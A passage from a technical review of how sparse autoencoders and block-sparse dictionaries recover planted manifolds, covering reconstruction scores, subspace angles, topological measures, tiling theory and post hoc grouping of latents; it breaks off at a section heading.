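The weekday-style tiling from the first section can be worked out exactly. Place n atoms at equal angles around a unit circle, with non-negative latents and only the nearest atom active. Each atom covers the angles up to a = π/n on either side of it. For a point at angle φ from its atom, the best latent is cos φ and the squared error is sin²φ. Averaging over the tile gives

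mean squared error = 1/2 − sin(2a)/(4a)

The total variance is 1, so R² is 1 minus this error. If only two atoms remain, they reconstruct their own tiles as well as before and contribute nothing elsewhere, so their joint R² is 2/n times the full value.

| | 4 atoms | 8 atoms | 24 atoms | One two-dimensional block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² with all atoms | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.994 | 1 |
| R² with the best two atoms | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 1 |
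| Share of the circle on which each atom fires | 25% | 12.5% | 4.2% | 100% |
| Support size at the 10% threshold | 4 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Receptive-field spread, without filtering | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.07 | about 1 |
| Angle between the circle's plane and the plane of two perpendicular atoms | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |

Adding atoms improves the total reconstruction but worsens the restricted score. At n = 24, the full dictionary reconstructs the circle almost perfectly, but its best two atoms explain only 8% of it, while a two-dimensional block explains all of it. In their single-circle runs, Michaud and colleagues judged the tiling by its loss and by plots. Loss falls as the tiles get finer, so it cannot distinguish a dictionary that tiles the circle with 24 atoms from one that captures its plane.

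The reconstruction also has a local defect despite its R² of 0.994. Within a tile, it moves only along the atom's direction, towards or away from the centre, by less than 1% of the radius. Two points on opposite sides of an atom at the same distance from it get identical reconstructions. The output is effectively 24 separate spots instead of a continuous circle.

### Comparing subspaces

The last row of the table uses principal angles, the standard way to compare two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest available among vectors perpendicular to those already used. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) gives the calculation. If the columns of U and U′ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the singular values of UᵀU′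 are the cosines of the angles.

The largest angle is more sensitive than R². Suppose a block shares one axis with the circle's plane but tilts the other by 20°. Projection onto the block loses sin²(20°)/2, or 5.8%, of the variance, so R² is still 0.94. But the farthest point on the circle is sin(20°) times the radius, or about a third of the radius, from the block. Dalili and Mahdavi bound this worst-case distance in their analysis of how many samples it takes to estimate a feature's subspace.

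Averages over the angles need a baseline and a limit on subspace size. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama handles cyclic concepts, averages the cosines and compares the result with the averages for 1,000 pairs of random subspaces. It notes that the average is 1 whenever the larger subspace contains the smaller. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) defines an overlap with the same property. A 16-dimensional block that contains a circle's plane would therefore score 1 even if it also contained several other factors. One remedy is to compare only the directions that a block uses. Dalili and Mahdavi do this when they measure overlap between learned groups, keeping the directions that explain 90% of the variance of a group's output.

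Latents can span a feature's subspace perfectly and still reconstruct the feature poorly. In the table, two perpendicular tiles span the plane exactly but reconstruct almost nothing. The same happens in trained dictionaries with Dalili and Mahdavi's flat features. With eight atoms per group and four groups active, about two groups, the minimum, were enough to span a 16-dimensional feature. But the dictionary reconstructed only 83% of the variance within those subspaces, because four active groups cannot cover several large features at once.

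Their comparison with a TopK SAE also uses two different counts. The hundreds of atoms mentioned earlier, 647 on average, are those that produce 90% of the SAE's output within a feature's subspace. For the grouped dictionary, they count the groups needed to span 90% of the subspace, which came to 2.1. The second count ignores how often the groups fire, so comparing the two numbers overstates how much more compact the groups are.

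### Why a high R² can leave the coordinates useless

Per-block R² measures how well a block reproduces vectors, but the researcher usually wants to know the position on the shape, such as the weekday or the angle. A block can score 1 without making that position easy to read off.

One harmless part of the problem is that no single latent in a block has a fixed meaning, because the axes can be rotated freely, as noted earlier. If the atoms are not perpendicular, the latents can trace a thin ellipse while the decoded contributions form a perfect circle. Fel and colleagues therefore apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the decoded contributions, which orders the directions by variance. This does not fix the axes for a circle, because every direction in its plane has the same variance.

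A fair score first aligns the recovered coordinates with the planted ones. Let Y hold the recovered coordinates and T the true ones, one sample per row and both centred. If the singular value decomposition of YᵀT is UΣWᵀ, the rotation or reflection that best maps Y onto T is Q = UWᵀ. The score is the error of YQ on half of the samples, with Q fitted on the other half. For a circle, this error is an average angle.

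A general linear regression is a looser test, since it can also stretch and shear. *Transformers learn factored representations* uses one to compare activations with a known geometry and reports the root-mean-square error. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests an SAE-based method on a small transformer that must track five hidden processes at once, and reports a mean held-out R² of 0.61 against the known geometries. The regression should use only the block or atoms matched to the factor, because the test becomes too loose when it can use the whole dictionary. Given all 24 tiles, for example, it recovers the circle with an R² of at least 0.994.

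The more serious problem is that a block supplies coordinates for the flat space around a shape, not for the shape itself. It can reproduce a Swiss roll perfectly without unrolling it. In the unnormalised formula, two points on neighbouring turns can be 6.3 units apart in a straight line but about 60 units apart along the roll, so a user who assumes that nearby latents represent similar values would be badly wrong.

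High variance in a few directions can also hide the loss of a whole coordinate. One torus that Bhalla and colleagues plant has major radius R = 2 and tube radius r = 0.5. If a two-dimensional block covers the torus's wide plane, only r²/2 of the total variance R² + r², or 2.9%, lies outside it. The block scores 0.97 even though it flattens the torus, merging points on the top and bottom so that no decoder can tell them apart. The reverse can happen with a helix. A straight line along its axis loses the curve but keeps the position, because height alone determines θ.

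### Distances and holes

Geodesic distance, the distance along a shape, can be used to test whether a dictionary has kept neighbours together. For planted data, the true distances can be calculated from the shape's formula. The recovered distances are estimated by connecting each decoded contribution to its nearest neighbours and adding up the lengths along the shortest path between two points. The score is the rank correlation between the recovered and true distances. For the flattened torus, the recovered distance from top to bottom is zero. The method needs dense samples, and one false link between two turns of a Swiss roll can make many of the estimated distances too short.

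Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, score straight-line distances instead. They choose a candidate shape, compute the distance dᵢⱼ that it implies between each pair of labels, and fit a linear projection W of the activations to match. On held-out points they compute the stress

S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ²

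which is zero for a perfect match. For a circle, dᵢⱼ is the length of the chord between two points. Fitted to a block's decoded contributions, the same score would test a dictionary. The authors warn that rival shapes often get very similar stress, and they use repeated cross-validation and significance tests to choose between them. In a benchmark, it is therefore worth computing the stress of a few wrong shapes as a control.

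Bhalla and colleagues use a stricter measure, the Hausdorff distance, for dictionaries whose atoms are points instead of directions. It is small only if every recovered point lies close to the shape and every point of the shape has a recovered point nearby. For the circle with 24 tiles, the distance is 0.13 because the edges of the tiles are empty. It is a worst-case measure, so a single outlier can make it large.

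The Betti numbers β₀, β₁ and β₂ describe a shape's topology by counting its connected pieces, loops and enclosed voids, regardless of distances. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) uses them to tell apart the shapes that networks form when they learn modular addition. It gives (1, 0, 0) for a disc, (1, 1, 0) for a circle and (1, 2, 1) for a torus. A sphere has one void and no loops, as *AdaBet* (2025) explains.

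A finite sample of points has no holes, so persistent homology joins points within a distance ε of each other, fills in every group whose members are all joined, and repeats this as ε increases. Each hole appears at one value of ε and closes at a larger one. Holes that last over a wide range of ε probably belong to the shape, while short-lived ones are usually noise. *Manifold-Matching Autoencoders* (2026) compares the lists of values at which holes appear and close using a Wasserstein distance, roughly the total change needed to turn one list into the other. This gives a graded score, whereas comparing Betti numbers gives only a pass or fail.

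Persistent homology would detect the flattened torus, which has become a ring with one loop and no void, but it would miss tiling. The pooled output of the 24 atoms forms a loop that persists from ε = 0.26 to 1.73, so it looks like a single circle. Persistent homology also cannot distinguish many of the planted shapes from one another. A segment, a disk, a helix and a Swiss roll all have Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), and a Möbius strip has the same Betti numbers as a circle.

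The published benchmarks make little use of these shape scores. Fel and colleagues report per-block R² and show the recovered shapes as plots coloured by position. Bhalla and colleagues measure restricted R², support size and spread, but they use figures to support their claim that grouped atoms recover the topology of every shape. Dalili and Mahdavi score flat subspaces numerically but judge their circle, sphere and helix from plots and activation curves. Plots reveal gross failures, such as a shape torn into pieces, but they are poor evidence of success because a reader sees a few selected factors in at most three dimensions and cannot tell a slightly distorted circle from a correct one.

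### Seeds and averages

The rerun in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* trained ten block dictionaries that differed only in their random seed. They recovered segments, spheres, helices and tori well in nearly every run, but the other shapes in only some. Every factor fitted into a single block in at least one run, so someone using only one seed could easily have concluded, wrongly, that a particular circle was impossible to recover.

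The mean R² in the rerun was 0.77, well below the 0.93 to 0.97 that Fel and colleagues report on almost the same data. The rerun used a fixed setting of 256 blocks of three atoms, while Fel and colleagues report the best setting from a sweep. This may explain part of the gap, though training details could matter as much. Most factors were either recovered by one block or split in two, which the mean doesn't show, so the share of factors above a stated threshold is easier to interpret.

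Comparing atoms between runs is a poor test of stability, because two runs can divide a circle at different places and still preserve the same geometry. Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs trained on the same language model and found that their atoms matched only weakly, while their latents on points from a known manifold matched strongly.

### A minimal set of scores

A benchmark report should contain at least the following, for each type of shape and over five or more seeds.

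- **Detection:** the precision and recall of the matched block's firing against the active mask, and the number of factors that share a block.
- **Reconstruction:** per-block R² with the block size stated, next to the least-squares ceiling and the R² of the best single direction. For an SAE, use restricted R² at the embedding dimension and say whether latents can be negative.
- **Fragmentation:** the number of blocks or atoms needed to reach 90% of the ceiling.
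- **Subspace:** the largest principal angle between the planted subspace and the directions the block uses.
- **Position:** the held-out coordinate error after rotation and reflection, plus geodesic agreement for rolled shapes and Betti numbers for shapes with holes.
- **Budget:** the explained variance of the whole activation, with the dictionary size and the average number of active latents.

Fel and colleagues apply description length and stable rank to real activations. These measures need no planted shape, but they cannot replace any of the scores above. Intervention scores require a model that uses the shape, and synthetic data do not come with one.

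## How standard sparse autoencoders treat planted manifolds

SAEs with single-direction atoms usually spread a planted shape over more atoms than are needed to span its subspace. This happens partly because of the training objective and partly because of the simple encoder that computes the latents.

### One circle

In 2024, Engels and colleagues argued that a sparsity penalty favours many atoms in a circle's plane over just two. Their toy test is consistent with this, since it found a circle by clustering atoms on cosine similarity, which works only if the circle's atoms point in similar directions.

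Michaud and colleagues later studied the effect of dictionary size by training ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a unit circle. They plotted the atoms and the arc on which each latent fires for dictionaries of 4, 8 and 24 latents. With more latents, each one fires on a smaller part of the circle and the total loss falls slightly. The loss levels off only after dozens of latents, although three atoms are enough to reconstruct a circle perfectly.

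We can calculate the possible gain by assuming that n atoms are evenly spaced and that every point gets the best possible latents rather than a trained encoder's output. Each point lies between two neighbouring atoms, which can reconstruct it exactly with latents whose sum averages tan(π/n)/(π/n). The table uses λ = 0.1, the value Michaud and colleagues used in their hypersphere runs, and its losses account for the slight shrinkage that the penalty causes.

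| Atoms | Average sum of latents for exact reconstruction | Lowest loss at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 | 0.122 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 0.103 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 0.098 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.0975 |

Going from 4 atoms to 8 brings most of the gain. The gaps between atoms close much more slowly in higher dimensions. On a sphere in eight-dimensional space, using ten times as many atoms reduces the spacing by only 28%. This fits the hypersphere runs, where the autoencoders used at least 10,000 latents on the higher-dimensional spheres and the loss still did not level off.

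### Why the L1 penalty rewards extra atoms

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that extra atoms lower the L1 loss even when the dictionary already contains a perfect basis for the feature. Their argument is easiest to follow on a circle with two perpendicular atoms, v₁ and v₂, and the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

1. The penalty makes the best latents slightly too small. Each one falls short of the true coordinate by λ/2.
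2. At a point where both coordinates are positive and larger than λ/2, this leaves a residual r = (λ/2)(v₁ + v₂).
3. Now add a third atom w. Raising its latent slightly from zero reduces the squared error at a rate of 2(w·r) and costs λ, so it pays whenever w·r is greater than λ/2.
4. For the diagonal atom w = (v₁ + v₂)/√2, w·r is √2 times λ/2. The new atom therefore lowers the loss although it adds nothing to the span.

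In d dimensions the factor is √d instead of √2, so the incentive is stronger for larger subspaces. Adding an atom in any direction in the subspace that isn't already a basis vector or its opposite lowers the loss for some range of points. At λ = 0.1, a point on the diagonal of the circle has a loss of about 0.136 with the two basis atoms and 0.0975 with an atom of its own.

Dalili and Mahdavi also consider a dictionary that contains the basis and spare copies of its atoms. Rotating one copy towards the diagonal by even a tiny angle lowers the loss, so this dictionary is not a local minimum.

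*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* extends this argument to dictionaries of unlimited width. One atom pointing directly at a data point reconstructs it with a lower sparsity penalty than two atoms pointing elsewhere. With unlimited width, an optimal dictionary can therefore have one atom for every ray from the decoder's bias that contains data. A segment centred on the bias lies along two such rays, so two atoms are enough however wide the dictionary is. A circle crosses infinitely many rays, so this dictionary would use infinitely many atoms for it.

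When an activation sums contributions from several shapes, the relevant rays are directions of the whole activation vector. Two perpendicular contributions of length 1 incur an L1 penalty of 2λ if each has its own atom, but about 1.41λ if one atom represents their sum. The L1 optimum for an extremely wide dictionary would therefore have atoms for combinations like "cold Tuesday" and would not separate the two shapes. Practical dictionaries are far narrower than this, since 48 factors with four active at a time give 194,580 possible active sets, before counting positions on each shape.

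These results assume the best possible latents for every point. They don't show that training produces such a dictionary, and they don't cover TopK, which has no L1 penalty.

### When the radius varies

Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on shells of points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the centre, and these SAEs stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. The theory above suggests that the varying radius should make no difference, because such a shell has the same rays as a sphere, so tiling should still help. Michaud and colleagues think these SAEs instead learn a basis, with one atom for the positive and one for the negative side of each axis. They found the same plateau with JumpReLU SAEs, which set a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

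The encoder probably explains the difference. A ReLU latent fires wherever the activation extends far enough in one direction, so its boundary is a straight line (a flat surface in higher dimensions). At a fixed radius, the latent therefore covers a single arc, but the width of that arc changes with radius. With a threshold that makes it fire within 15 degrees of its direction at radius 0.5, the latent fires within 76 degrees at radius 2. If the threshold is instead set for 15 degrees at radius 2, the latent never fires below radius 1.93. No single threshold gives a narrow wedge at every radius, and JumpReLU has the same limitation.

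In a TopK encoder without biases, by contrast, multiplying the activation by a positive constant leaves the ranking of the latents unchanged, so the encoder can select a latent throughout a wedge that has the same angle at every radius. Bhalla and colleagues saw a similar contrast on the weekday circle in Llama, where TopK latents divided the space by angle and L1 latents divided it along straight boundaries. If this explanation is right, the plateau that Michaud and colleagues found may not appear with TopK. The random-intensity test suggested earlier would show whether it does.

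### What tiling costs other features

Atoms that tile one shape are not available for others. Michaud and colleagues model how an SAE with N latents would divide them among features. The i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and n latents reduce the loss on a feature to n^−β. A small β means that a feature can absorb many latents while its loss falls slowly. Minimising the total loss gives two regimes:

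- If α < β, the number of features that get at least one latent grows in proportion to N.
- If β < α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents discover only five times as many features.

A single manifold can take up most of the latents if it is common enough. In the simulation mentioned earlier, which had 100 million latents but discovered only 3 million features, the most common feature is a manifold and every other feature needs one latent. Adding a latent to a manifold that already has n reduces the loss by about βn^−(1+β), while discovering feature number D reduces it by D^−1.5. At β = 0.05, the two reductions are equal when the manifold has about 97 million latents and D is about 3 million. Another latent barely improves the reconstruction of the manifold at that point, but the manifold occurs about five billion times as often as the next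 undiscovered feature.

Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs are in this regime. They measured a β of about 0.05 on hyperspheres of six to eight dimensions with a fixed radius, but on shells the loss levels off so early that β is effectively infinite. They have two very rough estimates of α. The first comes from the scaling laws of language models and ranges from 0.07 to 0.34. The second uses how often latents fire in Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Firing frequency falls with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, which they take to mean an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model the slope is −(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative and put it in the harmless regime.

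They also measured how close each atom in Gemma Scope is to its nearest neighbour, because heavy tiling of a circle would produce nearly parallel atoms. In some of the SAEs, only 10 to 100 atoms had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97, and in the one SAE they examined more closely, those neighbours never fired. This is decent evidence against heavy tiling of circles and other curves, but weaker evidence for higher-dimensional shapes. For example, 10,000 atoms scattered over a sphere in eight dimensions would typically be about 20 degrees from their nearest neighbours, a cosine of 0.94.

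### When a few atoms are enough

The L1 results concern what the objective prefers. Bhalla and colleagues ask a different question: if a dictionary does contain the right few atoms, will its latents use them consistently? In their formal definition, an SAE captures a shape M at precision ε if there is one fixed set S of at most k atoms such that

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point x on M, summed over the i in S

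Here k is the embedding dimension of M, dᵢ is an atom and zᵢ(x) is its latent. A tiling fails this test no matter how well it reconstructs.

Their theorem guarantees capture under three conditions:

1. Some k atoms in the dictionary span exactly the subspace of the shape.
2. The dictionary is incoherent: the cosine between any two atoms has a magnitude of at most μ, with μ < 1/(2k − 1).
3. The reconstruction error on the shape is at most some small δ.

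The k atoms then capture the shape with an error of at most a constant times δ. The proof compares the code that the sparse decoder finds for a point with the exact code that uses only the k atoms. Both reconstruct nearly the same vector. Because the other atoms point in sufficiently different directions, a sparse code can put only a little weight on them, so dropping them barely changes the reconstruction.

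The second condition is strict. For a circle, μ must be below 1/3, so atoms must be more than 70.5 degrees apart. For a sphere, they must be more than 78.5 degrees apart. Three lines in a plane can't all be more than 60 degrees apart, so the theorem excludes tiling by assumption. It also excludes ordinary SAEs on a centred circle, because their non-negative latents require at least three atoms in the plane, and at least one pair of these will have a cosine of magnitude 0.5 or more.

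The theorem also applies to only one shape at a time. In the planted mixtures of Bhalla and colleagues, the four active shapes together use about ten dimensions, so the same condition with k = 10 would require μ below 0.053. Any 512 directions in a 128-dimensional space include a pair with a cosine of at least 0.077, so no dictionary of the size they trained can meet this condition. The guarantee therefore does not extend to their benchmark, though the condition is a worst-case one and recovery may well be possible without it.

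The theorem also does not cover the trained encoder. The proof computes latents by orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the atom best aligned with the part of the input not yet explained, then refits all the latents chosen so far. An SAE's encoder cannot adjust one latent based on which others are active, so an SAE can have suitable atoms and still fail the definition.

### The three sparsity regimes

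When Bhalla and colleagues varied the budget of their SAEs from 3 to 25 active latents, restricted R² peaked at about four, the number of active shapes. At low budgets they found shattering, in which different shapes share atoms and each shape is split across unrelated groups of atoms. They found capture at intermediate budgets and dilution at high ones.

The results at both low and high k make sense given how TopK works. With three active latents for four active shapes, at least one shape cannot have a latent of its own. With 25 active latents for about ten dimensions, at least half are redundant, but TopK keeps them active and the loss doesn't penalise duplication. The dictionary also has about eleven atoms per shape, several times the number needed to capture one.

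The evidence for a decline below the peak at four is thin, because three was the only lower budget tested. SAEs at the peak also may not meet the formal definition of capture. Four latents for four shapes is one each on average, and if only one of two atoms can fire at a time, the pair explains at most half the variance of a circle. At higher budgets, the scoring problem described earlier can also lower the result.

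The best budget also depends on the score. In the same experiment, Bhalla and colleagues analysed which latents fire together and found that the latents separated most cleanly into groups at budgets of about 8 to 16. Someone who plans to group latents afterwards should probably not choose the budget by restricted R² alone.

### How many atoms a tight budget requires

Suppose an SAE may use only k atoms for a feature that spans d dimensions, with k less than d. It then has to use different atoms for different parts of the feature, and Dalili and Mahdavi prove a lower bound on how many it needs. If the points lie at distance t from the origin and each must be reconstructed to within ε, the number of atoms N satisfies

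N ≥ C(t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

where C does not depend on ε. The proof compares areas. The points that a given set of k atoms can reconstruct to within ε form a thin band on the sphere, with an area proportional to at most (ε/t)^(d−k). There are at most kNᵏ ways to choose up to k atoms, and together their bands have to cover the feature.

The table gives the growth in this bound when the error has to be ten times smaller.

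| Atoms active at once | Circle (d = 2) | Sphere (d = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 | none, since two atoms give zero error | 3.2 times |
| 3 | none | none, since three atoms give zero error |

For a circle, the number of atoms needed can be calculated directly. With one active atom and latents of either sign, it takes 16 atoms to reconstruct every point to within 0.1, and 158 to within 0.01. Non-negative latents need about twice as many. The number grows much faster for higher-dimensional features. With four active atoms, a 16-dimensional feature needs at least 1,000 times as many atoms to reduce the error tenfold, up to a constant factor.

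The bound assumes that the feature fills at least a patch of the sphere in its subspace. A helix does not, because the directions to its points form only a curve. With one active atom, the number of atoms needed to tile a helix grows in proportion to t/ε, even though the helix spans three dimensions. The number of atoms needed for tiling therefore depends on intrinsic dimension as well as embedding dimension.

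Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to sums of s features by replacing ε with ε + η + μst, where η is the noise and μ is the largest cosine between unit vectors in two feature subspaces. This makes the bound much weaker. With four active features and μ = 0.05, the new error term is at least 0.2t, so requiring a more accurate reconstruction can't raise the bound above its value at an error of 0.2t.

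Their experiment with flat features of 1 to 16 dimensions shows what a limited budget does in practice. With 64 active latents, a TopK SAE used very nearly two atoms per dimension:

| | 1 dimension | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms per feature, 64 active latents | 2.0 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
| Atoms per feature, 32 active latents | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 646.8 |
| Variance explained, 32 active latents | 99.6% | 98.5% | 96.7% | 94.3% | 47.1% |

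The SAEs of Michaud and colleagues also stopped at two atoms per dimension on shells. But the SAE here had only 4,096 atoms, slightly less than two for each of the roughly 2,200 planted dimensions, so it had none left over for tiling. A wider dictionary would have better tested whether TopK learns a basis even when it has enough atoms to tile.

With 32 latents, the SAE reconstructed the smaller features almost completely but the largest one poorly. Most of the 647 atoms probably belong mainly to other features and contribute small fragments to this one. If they tiled it finely, the SAE would reconstruct it well, but the SAE explained less than half of its variance.

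### Is tiling a mistake?

A tiling does not provide one unit for the whole weekday circle, but it can still encode position well. If neighbouring tiles overlap so that two latents fire at each point, the relative sizes of their activations give the exact angle. The individual latents may also be easier to describe, because "Tuesday" is a more natural label than "the cosine of the weekday angle".

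Tiling can also be the sparser option. Bhalla and colleagues point out that the number of local detectors, unlike the number of atoms needed for capture, depends on the intrinsic dimension. A curve that winds through 30 dimensions needs about 30 active latents under capture but perhaps one or two under tiling. For such a curve, low restricted R² at the embedding dimension might simply mean that the SAE learned a sparser code.

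Dilution is harder to defend because it is redundant, and therefore less sparse than a clean tiling. Bhalla and colleagues consider it the real problem for interpretability, because the latents still contain the geometry but follow no clear organising principle. The lack of a clear principle also makes the latents harder to regroup afterwards.

### Comparing SAE designs

The evidence is very uneven across the different designs, which include BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a batch of inputs, so the number kept can vary between inputs. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries, in which a small first group of atoms has to reconstruct the activation without the rest.

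| Design | One planted shape | Sums of planted features |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Tiles at a fixed radius, about two atoms per dimension on shells (Michaud and colleagues); local latents (Dalili and Mahdavi) | No result in these studies |
| JumpReLU | About two atoms per dimension on shells (Michaud and colleagues) | No result in these studies |
| TopK | Local latents (Dalili and Mahdavi) | Best restricted R² near four latents, dilution at high budgets (Bhalla and colleagues); about two atoms per dimension for flat features if the budget is large enough (Dalili and Mahdavi) |
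| BatchTopK | Local latents (Dalili and Mahdavi) | No result in these studies |
| Matryoshka | No result in these studies | No result in these studies |

Only Dalili and Mahdavi have compared several SAE designs side by side on planted shapes. They trained ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on a circle, a sphere and a helix, and all three designs assigned atoms to local regions. The TopK and BatchTopK SAEs could use four latents per input, and no shape spans more than three dimensions. Even a full signed basis for the sphere, which has six atoms, needs only three to fire at once. The covering bound therefore did not force these SAEs to split any of the shapes, so training seems biased toward splitting even without an L1 penalty.

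Their plots make the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. They colour each point by the atom most closely aligned with it, so any dictionary with more than one atom in the subspace produces separate patches, even one that captures the shape. The activation curves for the circle and the helix are better evidence because they show that each latent fires on only part of the shape.

The only results for Matryoshka SAEs are on real activations. Bhalla and colleagues trained all five designs on Llama 3.1-8B with dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 atoms. As they allowed more atoms, the variance explained kept rising well after the number of atoms exceeded each manifold's embedding dimension, which they interpret as dilution. They averaged this curve over the designs, so it doesn't show whether any design does better than the others. A fair ranking would require testing all five on the same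 planted mixture, each over a range of budgets and widths.

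## Grouping the latents of a trained autoencoder

Post hoc grouping tries to work out which atoms of a trained SAE belong to the same shape. Because it starts after training, researchers can apply it to SAEs that already exist. Most versions follow the same steps:

1. Take an ordinary trained SAE.
2. Measure how closely each pair of latents is related, either from the directions of their atoms or from when they fire.
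3. Cluster the latents using these measurements.
4. For each cluster, set all other latents to zero and decode.
5. Inspect the resulting cloud of points, or score it if the data are planted.

Grouping the latents correctly can change the score a lot. In the earlier example of a circle tiled by eight atoms, the best two atoms reconstruct 24% of the variance, while all eight reconstruct 95%.

### Clustering by direction

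Engels and colleagues rely on tiles of the same shape pointing in similar directions. In the simplest version of their method, they link every pair of atoms whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, and each connected set of atoms becomes a cluster. They decode each cluster alone, ignoring activations on which none of its latents fires, and use PCA to project the results onto several planes. Two tests then look for irreducible features:

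- The **separability index** rotates the axes of a plane through 1,000 angles, estimates the mutual information between the two coordinates at each angle, and keeps the lowest value. A value near zero means that the cloud splits into two independent features.
- The **ε-mixture index** finds the narrow band that contains the largest share of the points. A large share suggests that the cluster combines features that do not occur together.

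A circle should score high on the first index and low on the second.

In the toy test with two circles in perpendicular planes, the active atoms of a 64-latent SAE lined up closely with the planes. Spectral clustering separated the atoms perfectly, and decoding each cluster recovered its circle almost exactly. The test was easy because the planes were perpendicular, the two circles never appeared in the same activation, and the experimenters set the number of clusters to two.

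On real activations, the tests narrow the search, but people still have to inspect the clusters. Engels and colleagues divided about 25,000 latents of a GPT-2 SAE into 1,000 clusters, and the weekday, month and year clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two indices. Spectral clustering proved difficult on a Mistral 7B SAE with 65,536 latents, so they linked each atom to its two nearest neighbours and removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, which produced about 2,700 clusters of 2 to 1,000 latents. They inspected roughly 2,000 clusters and found the weekday and month circles, but no other obviously interesting and clearly irreducible features.

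### Clustering by firing pattern

Bhalla and colleagues group latents by when they fire. They argue that direction is a poor guide to which atoms belong together, because atoms that capture a plane can be perpendicular and atoms that tile distant parts of a shape can point in opposite directions.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had already built "feature families" from latents that often fire together. However, a latent that fires on almost every input will fire together with almost every other latent, and two unrelated latents may fire together only because each tends to fire with a third. Bhalla and colleagues try to remove both effects with a four-step procedure that uses an Ising model, originally developed by physicists to describe magnets.

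1. Binarise the latents, with sᵢ = +1 if latent i fires and −1 if it doesn't.
2. Fit the model p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ), where the first sum runs over all pairs of latents. The field hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how latents i and j affect each other's chances of firing when all the others are held fixed.
3. Cluster the latents by the absolute size of their couplings, using the Louvain algorithm, which finds groups with unusually strong internal links.
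4. Run PCA on the latents of each group and look for a sharp drop in variance after the first few components, which would suggest a low-dimensional shape.

Exact fitting would require a sum over every possible firing pattern. Bhalla and colleagues instead use pseudo-likelihood, which amounts to predicting each latent from all the others:

P(sᵢ = +1 | the rest) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsⱼ)))

A penalty pushes weak couplings towards zero, and a statistical criterion that discourages unnecessary couplings sets its strength.

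For example, suppose a Tuesday latent and a January latent often fire together only because both appear in dates. The coupling between them is zero if the dictionary has a "date" latent that accounts for the connection, but it stays if no latent represents dates. The method can therefore remove only indirect connections that pass through other latents.

The signs of the couplings indicate how the SAE represents a shape. Couplings are positive under capture, because the atoms fire together, and negative under clean tiling, because one atom's firing rules out the others. Dilution produces a mixture of the two. Bhalla and colleagues average the signs within a group, which gives +1 if all the couplings are positive and −1 if all are negative.

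This average can misclassify an ordinary SAE that captures a circle. In the earlier example of four atoms, one in each direction along two perpendicular axes, the two atoms on each axis exclude each other, while the other four pairs often fire together. The average sign is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33, which looks like dilution.

### Eight latents around a circle

Suppose eight atoms lie 45 degrees apart around a circle, and the circle is one of several shapes that switch on and off in a mixture. The table compares the atoms' directions with their expected couplings.

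| Angle between two atoms | Number of pairs | Cosine | Coupling if one latent fires at each point | Coupling if two neighbours fire at each point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 8 | 0.71 | negative | positive |
| 90° | 8 | 0 | negative | negative |
| 135° | 8 | −0.71 | negative | negative |
| 180° | 4 | −1 | negative | negative |

The average cosine over all 28 pairs is −0.14, so a method that requires every member of a group to resemble every other would miss the circle. A graph method can still find it, because a cosine threshold of 0.5 links each atom to its two neighbours, forming a closed ring of eight. The objection of Bhalla and colleagues therefore applies less to connected graphs than to direct comparisons of pairs. But the ring forms only if there are enough atoms. With five evenly spaced atoms, the cosine between neighbours is only 0.31, which is below the threshold, so no atoms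 are linked.

The Ising model doesn't need neighbouring atoms to be similar. In the planted data of Bhalla and colleagues, each shape is active in one sample out of twelve, so each of a circle's eight tiles would fire in one out of 96. Tiles from two different circles would fire together about 83 times in a million samples, while two tiles from the same circle never would. The eight latents for a circle therefore exclude each other strongly enough to form a group. If only one fires at a time, however, their couplings are all alike, so the order of the tiles around the circle has to come from the atoms' directions.

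The final PCA check could also reject this group. With one active latent at a time, the activations of the eight latents have seven equally large principal components, so there is no early drop in variance. Running the check on the decoded vectors would avoid the problem, because they lie in a plane and have only two principal components.

The decoded cloud consists of eight short line segments, one for each atom. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* shows similar lines of points where only one latent in a family fires. Projecting the original activations onto the plane that the group spans gives a smoother picture. Bhalla and colleagues found that this projection showed the geometry of the weekday and colour shapes in Llama more faithfully than decoding the group or plotting its latents. But the projection also picks up any other active feature that overlaps with the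 plane. Their prompts varied little besides the concept of interest, so this interference was probably smaller than it would be in ordinary text.

### Results on planted shapes

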